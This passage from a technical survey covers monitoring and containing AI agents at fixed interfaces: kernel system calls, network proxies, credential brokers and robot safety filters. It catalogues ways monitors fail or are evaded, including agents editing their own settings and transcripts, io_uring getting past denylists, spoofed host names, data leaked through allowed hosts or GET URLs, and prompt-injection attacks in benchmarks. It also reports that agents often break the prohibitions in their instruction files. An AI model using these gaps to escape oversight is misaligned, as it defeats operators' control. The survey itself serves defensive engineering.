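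The last row of the table shows why good behaviour in a test can be misleading. Claude Code's model never reached the internal host because it never tried, although the shell would have let it. Li and colleagues suspect that the products' instructions and tools cause the differences, but they didn't separate these factors. The samples are also small. Li and colleagues calculate that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

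Other experiments bear on the assumption that the agent can't change the monitor or its stored history. In bypass mode, all three agents could write to their own settings files, and Gemini CLI could also do so in file-editing mode. The researchers didn't test whether the products would adopt the changes. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode, so a monitor that took its history from the transcript would depend on a record the agent can edit.

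General-purpose assistants have the same weakness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can install new skills and modify its own code, and three similar agents. In all four, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages, so anyone who gains control of the message-handling code could interfere with the file checks.

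Li and colleagues also scored common defences against Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor. Rules in the prompt met none, while a sandbox enforced by the host machine met all three. The sandbox's score is a little generous, because they counted a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance, whereas Anderson wanted the mechanism itself to be small enough to analyse completely. A Linux sandbox depends on a kernel with many millions of lines of code, and a kernel bug can defeat a good policy.

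### Old calls keep working, and new ones appear

The induction argument assumes that the list of operation types stays fixed while a rule is in force. Linux's compatibility policy protects existing system calls but allows new ones, so the list can grow. System calls are "expected to never change and always be available", according to the Linux kernel documentation's *ABI stable symbols*. The kernel's developers have kept closely to this, though the Linux man-pages list includes a few removals, such as `_sysctl` in version 5.5. The interface "will only be added to over time", according to the kernel documentation's *Documentation / ABI / stable / syscalls*.

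*Analyzing a decade of Linux system calls* counted 396 calls in December 2014, 76 of them added in the previous ten years. Juszkiewicz (2020), in *system calls by kernel version*, compared kernel versions 3.0 to 5.11 and found at least 80 additions, using a method he called far from perfect. The periods overlap, so the two figures shouldn't be summed, but each works out to roughly eight new calls a year. Version 5.1 alone added 24, mostly because older clock formats run out in 2038.

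The list of system calls grows slowly compared with an agent's tools, and an agent without administrator rights can't add to it, whatever scripts it writes. The list changes when the operator updates the kernel, so the engineer knows when to review it.

That review has to check whether new calls resemble existing ones, as well as count them. Of the 76 additions in the 2014 study, 40 were siblings, meaning calls similar in function, and often in name, to another call. For example, `openat` opens files much as `open` does, so a monitor that watches for opened files needs to include both. The Linux kernel documentation's *Adding a New System Call* includes a reminder to update the kernel's own audit system whenever a new call resembles one for opening files or running programs. Anyone who maintains a separate monitor has to update it in the same cases.

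The kernel can also gain new functions under existing system call numbers. Some calls, such as `ioctl` and `fcntl`, are collections of commands, and the kernel developers recommend adding to a collection when the new function is simple or closely related to the existing ones. For calls with many arguments, they recommend putting the arguments in a structure in the program's memory and passing a pointer to it. Later versions can then add fields without breaking compatibility, but a seccomp filter can't read anything in the structure.

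io_uring is the best-known addition to Linux that affected monitors. It lets programs perform input and output without the calls that older monitors watched. Those calls kept working, so Linux kept its compatibility promise, but a monitor that blocked only a list of dangerous calls became incomplete when the operator updated the kernel. A monitor with a list of permitted calls would have refused io_uring until someone had reviewed it, so a monitor at the system call boundary has to deny unknown operations by default.

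Denying system calls by default can break a working program, because an update to the C library may replace an old call with a newer variant that the filter doesn't allow. An engineer can reduce this risk by having the filter return the error that an older kernel gives for a call it doesn't have. Software written to run on several kernel versions will often respond to that error by falling back to the older call.

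Landlock's designers mostly chose compatibility. Its file and network rules deny only the kinds of access that the policy lists, so a kernel update can't make an existing sandbox stricter and break the program inside it. When a kernel update adds control over a new kind of access, old policies don't restrict it. Before its third version, for instance, Landlock couldn't stop a program from truncating a file (cutting off some or all of its contents), even if the program had no permission to write to it.

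On an old system whose kernel doesn't support Landlock, Salaün's sample code prints a message and carries on without it. That makes sense for a developer who wants some protection against bugs in their own application. Someone launching an agent under a safety rule would want the launcher to refuse to start the agent.

Landlock's newest rules, from October 2026, take the stricter approach. They cover capabilities, which are separate pieces of administrator power, and namespaces, which give a process its own view of parts of the system. A policy that controls either category denies every capability or namespace type in it that isn't explicitly allowed, including any that future kernels add. The namespace rule also covers six system calls that can give a process access to a namespace. The advantage of checking at the security hooks is that engineers can write a rule about the effect, while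 the kernel's developers find the calls that lead to it.

### A narrower interface built for agents

A designer who doesn't need compatibility with existing Linux software can start from a much shorter list of calls. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes Anima OS, an experimental operating system in which agents run as WebAssembly programs. Code compiled to WebAssembly can compute freely within its own memory but can affect the outside world only by calling functions that the host provides. Anima OS provides 18 of these functions, for files, networking, memory, agent operations, a database and MCP tools.

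Each program declares in advance which host functions it will use, and the system refuses to load a program that requests one outside a fixed list of 18. An agent can write any number of tools that combine these functions in any order, but it can't add new functions to the list. The list is short enough for one person to check every entry. Son found that 15 of the functions pass through a checking gateway in the kernel and that the other three only read descriptive information.

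Son originally claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths into the rest of the system. A new test program listed 59 paths and found that the gateway covered 43. Of the other 16, ten needed no check, but six were system calls that handle stored data, fetches or messages without passing through the gateway. Son withdrew the claim. An agent confined to WebAssembly shouldn't be able to make those six calls, provided that the compiler enforces the confinement correctly, but compilers of this kind have had bugs that broke it. If the author of a small system can miscount its paths, an engineer working with Linux should expect to miss some too.

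One of the 18 functions can call any of 20 registered MCP tools, so an agent can do more than the short list suggests. The function resembles `ioctl`, a single system call that accepts many commands. The gateway therefore has to check which tool the agent is calling and with what arguments, as well as whether the agent may use the function at all. It refuses tool names that it doesn't recognise.

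For each tool call, the gateway applies fixed rules and then uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to classify the call as dangerous or harmless. The rules take about 11 microseconds and the model about 358 milliseconds. On 101 test calls that Son wrote and labelled, the gateway stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and wrongly stopped 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model, it stopped only 10 of the 37. If the model isn't available, the gateway refuses every call. The gateway checked all seven of the dangerous calls it let through, as complete mediation requires, but misclassified them.

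The narrow interface makes omissions easier to find, but it takes away most of the software that today's agents use. Before Live-SWE-agent could work under Anima OS, someone would have to port or replace the shell, the standard commands and the programming languages that its tools depend on.

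## Network traffic and service APIs as the fixed interface

When an agent posts a message, changes a cloud server's settings or uploads a file, the effect happens on someone else's computer. The kernel on the agent's machine can block the request but usually can't read it, because it is encrypted. A monitor at a proxy or at the service that receives the request can read it.

### One upload, read at three points

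Suppose `publish` sends its bundle to a file-sharing service at `files.example.com`. It uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. What a monitor can read depends on where it is:

| Position of the monitor | What it can read | A rule it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, when the script connects | Address 203.0.113.20, port 443 | Connect only to listed addresses |
| Network, when the TLS connection starts | Usually the name `files.example.com` | Connect only to listed hosts |
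| Proxy that decrypts the traffic | `POST /v1/shares` and the 48,210 bytes of `bundle.zip` | Download from this host but never upload |

A request's destination address is weak evidence of its purpose. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a software package and sending data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. Addresses also change, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends rules about host names. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on agents in healthcare, includes maintaining address lists among its practical difficulties.

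Monitors have been able to read the host name because clients traditionally send it unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026, specifies a way to encrypt it. The readable part of the message then contains only the name of the hosting provider's public server, so a monitor can tell which provider a script is contacting but not which of its sites. Looking for the field that carries the encrypted name doesn't help much, because clients that aren't using the feature may send a dummy version. Rescorla and colleagues suggest that organisations could disable the feature on the machines they manage, but this works only if the client software applies the setting, and a script written by an agent may not.

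Even when the hostname is readable, the client supplies it, so it may be false. Anthropic warns in its deployment documentation that its default proxy relies on this name without decrypting traffic, so code in the sandbox could reach hosts that aren't on the list. It recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic for stronger guarantees. Allowing a host also allows everything on it. Docker notes that allowing `github.com` allows all the user-generated content there, which an agent could use to send data out.

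After decryption, rules can refer to a web request's method (its type) and path. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, methods meant for retrieving information. That would stop `publish` from uploading its bundle with POST, but an agent could still disclose data in the web address of a GET request.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) illustrates why paths matter. In some of its programming tasks, agents had to repair a Go project, and the public Go package registry also serves later versions of that project, which contain the repair. Blocking the registry would have cut off packages the agents needed, so the researchers first refused the paths for that project and its copies, then applied the general permission for the registry.

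A request's body is harder to use than its headers. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), a widely used proxy bases its decisions on header fields, but the part of an AI request that matters may be in the body. For `publish`, the body is a zip file that a proxy would have to unpack and search. Tracking the customer data on the agent's machine before the upload may work better.

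### What decryption costs

Joos and Pradel force outgoing traffic through a decrypting proxy by checking connections at the system call boundary. The monitor lets a tool connect only to its own machine or to the proxy. The proxy decrypts each request and submits its method, address and body to the same checks that cover files and processes. A fixed list settles the common cases and a language model judges the rest, but for connections that don't use web protocols, the model receives only the host and port. Across 340 attacks on a coding agent, the whole system reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. Without attacks, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with the system and 71.47% without it.

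To decrypt the traffic, the proxy has to stand in for the service. The operator configures the sandbox to trust certificates that the proxy issues, so `publish` accepts the proxy as `files.example.com`. The proxy decrypts the request, checks it and encrypts it again for the real service. The proxy also has to verify the real service's identity, because the script no longer does. It handles every password, access token and customer message in readable form, so anyone who breaks into it can read or alter them. People whose messages the agent handles may not know that the proxy can read them. An operator can reduce these risks by decrypting traffic only where a rule requires it and by not storing message bodies.

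*Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid these drawbacks. The kernel redirects each new connection to an interceptor before any packet reaches the destination. The interceptor resets the connection unless a separate verifier approves that specific connection before a deadline. This adds a median delay of 4.3 milliseconds. To check content, the system copies the text from the agent's encryption library just before encryption and holds the encrypted data until a model has scored the text. The connection stays encrypted to the real service, and the interceptor has no key.

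This works for an honest agent that has read hostile instructions, but not for hostile code. If a program uses its own encryption, the system blocks it, but a program can also show the monitor something other than what it sends. Gopalakrishna therefore relies on the content check only against hostile input. This is a serious limitation for agents that write and install their own tools. A decrypting proxy is safer for them, despite its drawbacks.

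### Giving the agent no credentials of its own

A network monitor covers only the network it is on. If the agent holds an API key, a secret string that gives access to a service, anyone who obtains the key can use it from another network. Surapani and colleagues explain that the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program, because it checks only the key.

One remedy is to keep the key in a proxy outside the agent's container. The healthcare deployment in *Caging the Agents* uses such a proxy, and an audit there had found 12 API keys in a single settings file. The broker in *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) also restricts what the agent can do with the key, by making web requests for the agent only if they fit a fixed schema.

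He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, issue authority separately for each change to cloud infrastructure. The agent may inspect the systems and propose changes, but only the broker can obtain the credentials to make them. In their main example, an agent wants to open port 443 in a cloud firewall to a range of internal addresses:

1. The agent proposes a contract that names the operation, the firewall group, the port and the address range.
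2. A separate admission service judges the proposal. If it approves, it signs a certificate containing the contract, the system state it relied on, a validity period, the policy version, a revocation number and a single-use code.
3. The agent's software sends the certificate and the actual request to the broker. The broker checks the signature, whether the request matches the contract, and whether the certificate is still valid under the current policy and revocation number.
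4. The broker compares the firewall's current state with the state at approval, and confirms that nobody has used the code before.
5. The broker confirms that something can enforce every limit in the contract. Amazon's cloud, AWS, can restrict a credential to one operation on one firewall group. If it can't also restrict the port and address range, a proxy under the broker's control must check them. If nothing can enforce a limit, the broker refuses the request.
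6. The broker marks the code as used and only then obtains a temporary credential. It makes the change and signs a record of the outcome. Refusals also get a signed record.

If the broker crashes partway through, it treats the certificate as used unless it can confirm that the change never happened. On AWS, the process added a median of 136.9 milliseconds, including 85.3 to check the firewall's current state and 46.7 to obtain the credential. This delay is acceptable for a firewall change but not for operations that a system performs thousands of times a second.

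He and Yu tested nine kinds of violation and fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker blocked every case. The cases targeted checks that the broker was built to make, so the results are evidence that the code follows the design, but they don't show that the design covers every attack. The broker enforced revocation more slowly than its other checks, taking up to 5.2 seconds to start refusing revoked certificates.

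Withdrawing permission may also fail to stop a request that has already passed its check. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) paused 30 such requests in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. All 30 took effect when allowed to continue, even though the permission behind them had been removed during the pause.

The broker depends on the cloud service rejecting changes from anyone else. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dependence for a similar scheme, in which each grant covers one fully specified action and works once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use a grant succeeded. But the scheme doesn't itself ensure complete mediation, meaning that every action is checked, because that depends on how the operator deploys it. He and Yu's broker also leaves the admission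 service to judge whether a change is wise, and it covers changes to infrastructure rather than ordinary reads. It wouldn't stop `publish` from sending a file to an unrelated service.

### Holding an effect until a judge can assess it

The broker needs a proposal for every change, which would be impractical for the many small effects of ordinary agent work. Some effects are also hard to judge when they happen. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows an online guide to set up a project. The guide includes a script that will run whenever the agent commits code (saves a set of changes to the project's history). Many legitimate projects use such scripts, and this one is revealed as malicious only when it runs and tries to send out a private key.

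The Kairos system runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and monitors the files and network traffic that cross the machine's boundary. Its network monitor is a decrypting proxy.

Kairos refuses any effect that an operator's rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as its destination, come from trusted sources and the destination may receive any sensitive data it contains. Kairos defers everything else, in a way that depends on the effect:

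| Deferred effect | What Kairos does | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Applies the change to a copy that only the agent can see | A normal result |
| Request that changes something, such as a POST | Holds the request at the proxy | A stand-in reply |
| Request that fetches something (GET) | Gets a decision before sending it | The real reply or a refusal |

This is an edit automaton of the kind that Ligatti and colleagues analysed, and it has the limit they described. Kairos can't make up the contents of a web page, so it never holds a GET request while the agent carries on. The HTTP method is only a rough guide to which replies the agent needs, though, because a POST that creates a record often returns an identifier that the agent needs for its next step.

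After Kairos defers an effect, the agent continues as if it had happened, and Kairos holds the effects that follow as part of the same group. Kairos has to resolve the group before the agent makes another request that changes something, before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the machine, and at the latest when the task ends. The prototype can keep only one group open, so it also has to resolve that group when another effect needs deferring.

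A judge, by default a language model, then receives the user's task, the policy, the held effects and the events that led to them. If the judge approves, Kairos merges the file changes into the real folder and sends the held requests. If not, Kairos discards them and notifies the agent, whose context still records them as successful. The judge cannot override a refusal by the policy.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, Kairos reduced the attack success rate against a GPT-4.1 agent from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% with no defence. When Hempel and colleagues refused everything the policy would have deferred, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. The security therefore came from the policy, and deferral and the judge allowed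 the agent to complete more tasks.

Open-ended work was harder. On the AgentDyn benchmark, successful attacks fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, while those with two or more kept 62%, which is a bad sign for agents that work for days. In a third test, where an attacker repeatedly rewrote the hostile instructions, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

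These benchmarks simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos through an adapter instead of at the virtual machine's boundary. For each tool, the policies specified whether its effect was reversible and which argument named the destination. Files and web traffic don't come with those labels, so results in real use could be worse. In a separate speed test of the real boundary, mediation added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request.

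Kairos might also miss the customer records in `publish`. It detects sensitive data by matching text in what leaves the machine, and Hempel and colleagues say it misses values the agent has transformed. `publish` compresses its files, which may prevent a match even though nobody meant to hide anything. If the user had named `files.example.com` in the task, the destination would count as trusted and the upload could go through without reaching the judge.

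### How fixed the interface is

Packet formats and web methods change very slowly, and an agent's script can't add to them. But even a compatible change can reduce what a monitor can read, as encrypting host names does.

Service APIs change much faster. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports an audit of one agent platform with about 204 documented endpoints, the operations that a service offers at its web addresses. The endpoints were spread over two versions of the API, working software had to use both, and some endpoints didn't work yet. An operator decides when to update a kernel, but a service's owner can add an endpoint at any time without asking the operator. The monitor therefore has to refuse endpoints that nobody has reviewed.

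Rules can also lose precision when a tool wraps a service. Santos-Grueiro checked one important control in each of 20 operations. The services' standard programming libraries kept the control in all 20, but the agent-tool versions kept it in only 11.

A stable list of endpoints is still not enough if one of them accepts instructions. An endpoint is bounded if the monitor can list every relevant effect of a request in advance from the request and the service's documentation. It is open-ended if the effect also depends on a program or text that the other side will act on, or on something that can change after the check. Three ordinary services come out differently:

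- **A cloud firewall** is bounded. The request names the operation, the group, the port and the addresses, and the service doesn't interpret anything further.
- **A code-hosting service** can be either. GitHub's own API lets a merge request name the exact commit that someone reviewed, but the agent tool that Santos-Grueiro tested had no such option. In all 25 trials where the code changed after approval, a request without the commit merged the changed code. With the commit named, none did. If merging also starts an automatic build, the request is open-ended again, because the build runs whatever the code contains.
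- **A database that accepts SQL**, a language for queries and changes, is open-ended. The same endpoint can count rows, copy the whole customer table or delete it, depending on the text of the request. An operator can make it bounded by offering a few prepared queries in which the agent fills in only values such as a date.

A message to another AI agent is also open-ended, and prepared forms help less with it because the receiving agent may act on any text it reads. The operator therefore has to limit what the receiving agent can do, using a monitor on that agent's own system calls and requests.

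## Actuator commands as the fixed interface

A robot's software can generate a new way to wipe a table, but it has to carry out the plan with the motors the robot already has. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual chain, in which a model selects an action, a controller turns it into commands, and actuators (motors and other parts that produce motion) carry them out. For an arm with seven joints, a velocity command is seven numbers, one per joint. Each number can take infinitely many values, but a script can't add an eighth joint. The types of command change only when someone alters the hardware or the motor controllers' software, which makes this interface more stable than Linux's system calls or a service's API.

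The software above that interface changes as quickly as any other agent's. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang et al., 2026) describes coding agents that write robot controllers as programs, rewrite them after failures and keep libraries of skills that worked. The researchers tested such an agent on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm must move household objects without touching a nearby obstacle. The prompt stated that rule. When the obstacle stood next to the target object, GPT-6 Astra on its own avoided it in 50.6% of episodes, but in only 19.4% after the researchers added a library of stored skills and a trained movement model.

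Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent replaying skills it had acquired in scenes without obstacles, where they were harmless, as `publish` was in its original setting. A more capable arm also gets far enough to hit things more often, but this can't explain the whole drop, because the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision also fell, from 30.6% to 11.9%.

### The smallest change that keeps a distance

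A safety filter monitors a robot's motion commands. Many times a second, it receives the command that the robot's software proposes, u_nom, and sends the motors a command u that may differ. A kernel can refuse an operation and leave the system unchanged, but a robot has no equivalent option, because standing still is also a command and can be dangerous. The filter therefore has to replace an unsafe command with a safer one.

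The engineer defines a function h(x) of the state x, which includes the positions of the robot and its surroundings. Here h is a safety margin rather than the history of operations. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, so the safe set is all states where h(x) ≥ 0. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

```
choose u to minimise  ‖u − u_nom‖²
subject to            ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)
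```

The term ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under the command u, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If there is always a command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the basic theory, with examples such as a robot that must walk on stepping stones.

Suppose a person stands 0.5 m from the robot's hand and the minimum distance is 0.3 m, so h = 0.2. If the hand approaches at speed v, the margin h shrinks at that speed, so ḣ = −v. With α = 2 per second, the condition becomes −v ≥ −0.4, so the hand may approach at no more than 0.4 m/s. If the software proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.4. It doesn't change any sideways part of the motion, because moving sideways doesn't reduce the distance at that instant.

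The cap falls as the hand gets closer to the person. At 0.4 m, h is 0.1 and the cap is 0.2 m/s. A hand that always moves at the cap still has 2.7 cm of margin after one second, and in theory never uses it all up. A larger α would allow a faster approach and later braking.

A robot arm can hit something with its elbow as well as its hand. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) therefore spreads hundreds of points over the arm's surface and gives each one its own condition. The joint velocities affect each point's margin linearly, so a standard solver can find the nearest permitted command in under two milliseconds. The paper applies this filter to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2% and the task success rate from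 49.1% to 55.5%.

Success didn't rise in every group of tasks, and it fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in the group that varied the target object. Some failures occurred because the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the model then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Xu and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of filters, which can alter a motion but can't choose another route or a grasp from the other side.

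Their alternative checks a whole route before the arm moves. It rejects any route that passes within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the agent then plans another. A similar check governs the final grasp or release. With both checks, the GPT-6 Astra agent avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of episodes, up from 34.4%, and succeeded in 81.2%, up from 50.0%. The two papers counted collisions differently, so their results don't show which method is safer. An engineer could use both methods, since the route check lets the agent replan and a filter can respond to something that moves after the check.

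### Keeping a way to stop

The distance example assumes that the hand can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that it can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to stop from 1.0 m/s. At 0.5 m from the person it hasn't broken the rule, but it is only 0.2 m from the limit, so it will end up 5 cm too close whatever the filter does. Actions that seem acceptable now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

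One solution is to make h depend on speed as well as distance. Another is to check for a feasible backup trajectory. The filter simulates each command followed by a manoeuvre that brings the robot to rest, and allows the command only if the whole path is safe, so the robot always has a plan to fall back on. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use this approach for a wheeled robot in *From Words to Safety*. Their filter samples 50 sequences of commands and refines the best one, looking for the sequence whose smallest safety margin is largest. Because the search is random and looks only a short way ahead, they don't claim a formal guarantee that a safe plan will always exist.

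A simpler design lets the complex software control the robot until a check fails, then switches to a trusted controller with one job, such as braking. Engineers can analyse that controller in advance, and the robot doesn't have to search for a plan in an emergency. But the switch interrupts the task, and the controller has to work from every state in which it might take over. Many filters combine the two designs. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of them by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed command unchanged.

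In *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues, 2026), the planner samples possible motions and carries out the first command of the best one that passes the safety check. If none passes, the robot stands still. The check requires every margin to keep at least 95% of its value from one 0.05-second step to the next, so a margin that starts at h₀ is at least 0.95ᵏh₀ after k steps and never becomes negative. The proof is by induction, like the one for software monitors, and requires no assumption about the model that chose the destination.

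The researchers tested this independence on a humanoid robot with four models: ChatGPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Fable 5 and NaVILA, a navigation model for legged robots. Each model received the same 15 instructions in a 12-metre-square indoor space. The robot collided in all 60 runs without the safety layer and in none of the 60 with it. That comparison exaggerates the layer's contribution, because the researchers also switched off the obstacle-avoiding planner in the unprotected runs. In a fairer test, both versions had a route planner and someone placed an unexpected obstacle in the robot's way. The robot collided in all 20 trials without the safety layer. With it, the robot never collided and reached its target in 14 of 20 trials. Even with no collisions in 60 runs, the true collision rate could be nearly 5%.

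### What the guarantee depends on

The filter's predictions are only as good as its model of how the robot moves. The theorem that Kulkarni and colleagues prove treats standing still as a valid backup from any safe state, because in their model the robot stops as soon as it receives the command. Legs and motors respond more slowly. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, measured what happens when a humanoid doesn't follow its instructions exactly. They gave a trained movement controller reference motions that would make the robot's arms collide, and placed filters before the controller, after it, or in both positions:

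| Position of the filter | Time steps with arms too close |
|---|---|
| No filter | 37.6% |
| Before the controller, on the reference motion | 8.5% |
| After the controller, on the joint torques | 0.35% |
| Both | 0.02% |

These are simulation results for one of the two controllers tested. Filtering the reference motion wasn't enough because the controller overshot it. A single filter worked best at the lowest position, closest to the motors. But on a real robot, the torque filter alone allowed small violations during fast movements because its model of friction and mass was imperfect. The robot held the limit best with both filters.

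State estimates matter just as much. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot with an older laser scanner. On complex tasks its collision rate fell from 91% to 8%, and the remaining collisions mostly involved thin wires, table edges, narrow poles and objects in blind spots. The filter could not keep a margin around objects missing from its map. Giving the filter its own sensors helps. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a fault in the tracker that located the robot for its task caused the robot to lose its way, but the robot still avoided obstacles.

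A safety filter can also fail because its map of obstacles, though accurate when made, is out of date. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that move for 1.5 seconds during an episode. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the arm collided in 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% with a filter that located the obstacle only at the start, and 27% with one that updated every position at each step. The updates and the filter's calculation took 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available, so a slightly slower computer would have missed the deadline.

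Finally, the guarantee holds only if at least one available command satisfies every condition at once. If the person in the distance example walks toward the hand at 1.0 m/s, the margin shrinks at that rate even if the hand stays still. The hand must then retreat at 0.6 m/s or more, so if its top speed is 0.5 m/s, no command satisfies the condition. Morton and colleagues give a similar case in which an obstacle approaches a standing humanoid whose filter doesn't allow it to lift its feet. Their filter relaxes the safety conditions when it can't satisfy them all, which keeps the robot under control but weakens the guarantee. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop instead, but stopping doesn't preserve the distance if the person keeps walking.

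### The same motion with a sponge and a knife

Picking up an object changes the effect of a robot arm's motor commands. With a bottle in its grip, the arm sweeps a larger space at the same joint velocities. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore add points around the held object and protect them from collisions in the same way as points on the arm. The arm avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes with these added points and 76.7% without them.

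But the filter treats a held object only as a shape. When an arm wipes a table beside a seated person, the same joint commands may be harmless with a sponge and dangerous with a knife of the same size. Suppose the operator wants the hand to stay 0.3 m from people when it holds a sponge and 0.5 m when it holds a knife. If the person is 0.5 m away, the margin is 0.2 m with the sponge and zero with the knife, so the hand may approach at 0.4 m/s in the first case and not at all in the second. The filter can enforce either distance, but something else has to recognise the object and choose which distance applies.

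Feng and colleagues use GPT-4o to convert an instruction into a form with fields for the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, and limits on speed and turning. For a vague instruction, such as to be extra careful near stairs, the rule can require the robot to be either far enough away or slow enough. Image models then find the object in the camera's view and mark its position on a map, and the filter enforces the resulting limits. GPT-4o prompts the user to clarify ambiguous instructions. It produced correct rules in 52 of 60 attempts and requested clarification in the other eight.

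The researchers ran each instruction five times in simulated homes and gardens, and compared this system with a filter that only avoided physical obstacles. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 35 seconds and obeyed both the instruction and the ordinary collision rules:

| Type of instruction | Runs | Success with the language-based filter | Success with the obstacle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
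| Don't pass beneath an object | 25 | 92% | 52% |
| Keep extra distance | 10 | 80% | 0% |
| Move slowly nearby | 30 | 90% | 10% |
| Two rules at once | 15 | 73% | 20% |
| Vague warnings | 10 | 60% | 0% |

Most failures of the language-based filter were timeouts rather than violations. Given vague warnings, the robot obeyed the rule in every run but often didn't reach the goal in time, because the system had marked too large an area as forbidden or the filter kept overriding the planner. The simulation provided exact positions and noise-free images, so these figures are weak evidence of how often perception fails in a real house. In a cluttered office, a real robot obeyed an instruction not to go under a standing desk, despite noisy depth readings.

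Some rules don't fit such a form. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) give the examples of rules against spilling a liquid, toppling an object indirectly and putting something heavy on a fragile surface. They trained a neural network that takes the scene, a written rule and a proposed action, and estimates how close the robot will come to breaking the rule. The same action in the same scene can therefore get different estimates under different rules. If the action would bring the robot too close to breaking the rule, the filter looks for a similar action with an acceptable estimate.

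They tested this filter on rules about which objects to avoid or grasp. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a block without hitting the objects named in the rule. Over 50 scenes, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46%, whether it received exact object positions or camera images. Task success fell from 100% to 60% with exact positions and to 40% with images. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 48% with exact positions but only to 72% with images. The robot wiped less than 9% of the dirt in both cases, compared with 62% without a filter.

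The filter did respond to the wording of the rule. When the researchers steered the arm toward an object in the block-moving task, the arm touched 26% of the forbidden objects and 74% of the objects the rule didn't mention. For objects that weren't in the filter's training, the gap nearly disappeared, at 52% and 60%.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether eleven existing vision-language models could recognise violations from camera images, using 250 scenes in which the robot had disturbed a forbidden object and 250 in which it hadn't. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy but recognised only 56.4% of the violations. Another model recognised 85.6% but raised false alarms in 64.4% of the safe scenes. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the eleven, and newer models may do better.

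Filters that use control barrier functions still guarantee mathematically that the robot stays within its limits, provided the conditions on models, sensors and timing hold. But a learned model now decides what those limits are. If it mistakes the knife for a sponge, the filter will use the 0.3 m limit and let the blade approach the person at 0.4 m/s without violating the guarantee. The filter that Tabbara and colleagues trained offers even less protection, because a neural network also estimates whether each action is safe.

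An engineer can limit the damage by making the strictest rule the default and relaxing it only when recognition is confident. Park and colleagues take a similar approach. They infer which object the arm is supposed to touch from the movement model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image influence its actions, and exempt that object from collision avoidance. If no object clearly stands out, the filter treats everything in the scene as an obstacle. This default doesn't help when the wrong object clearly stands out, and the exemption depends on the same model whose movements the filter is supposed to check.

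## Writing a safety rule in low-level terms

A robot can follow the instruction "be extra careful near stairs" only after someone has translated it into a distance and a speed. Rules for agents on ordinary computers need a similar translation, because people write them as sentences, while the kernel handles programs, file paths and network addresses.

Developers usually put such sentences in an instruction file, which a coding agent reads before it starts work. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites a survey that found instruction files in 90.6% of 2,853 open-source repositories. It also cites evaluations in which agents complied with individual instructions only 79.75% to 85.64% of the time. *Harness-IF* (2026) compares 12 agent builds and found that compliance was lowest for commands and prohibitions, at 76.0%, and highest for preferences, at 90.6%, possibly because a preference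 often matches what the model would do anyway. Safety rules are mostly prohibitions, so an operator who relies only on an instruction file can expect regular violations.

### Which written rules a kernel can enforce

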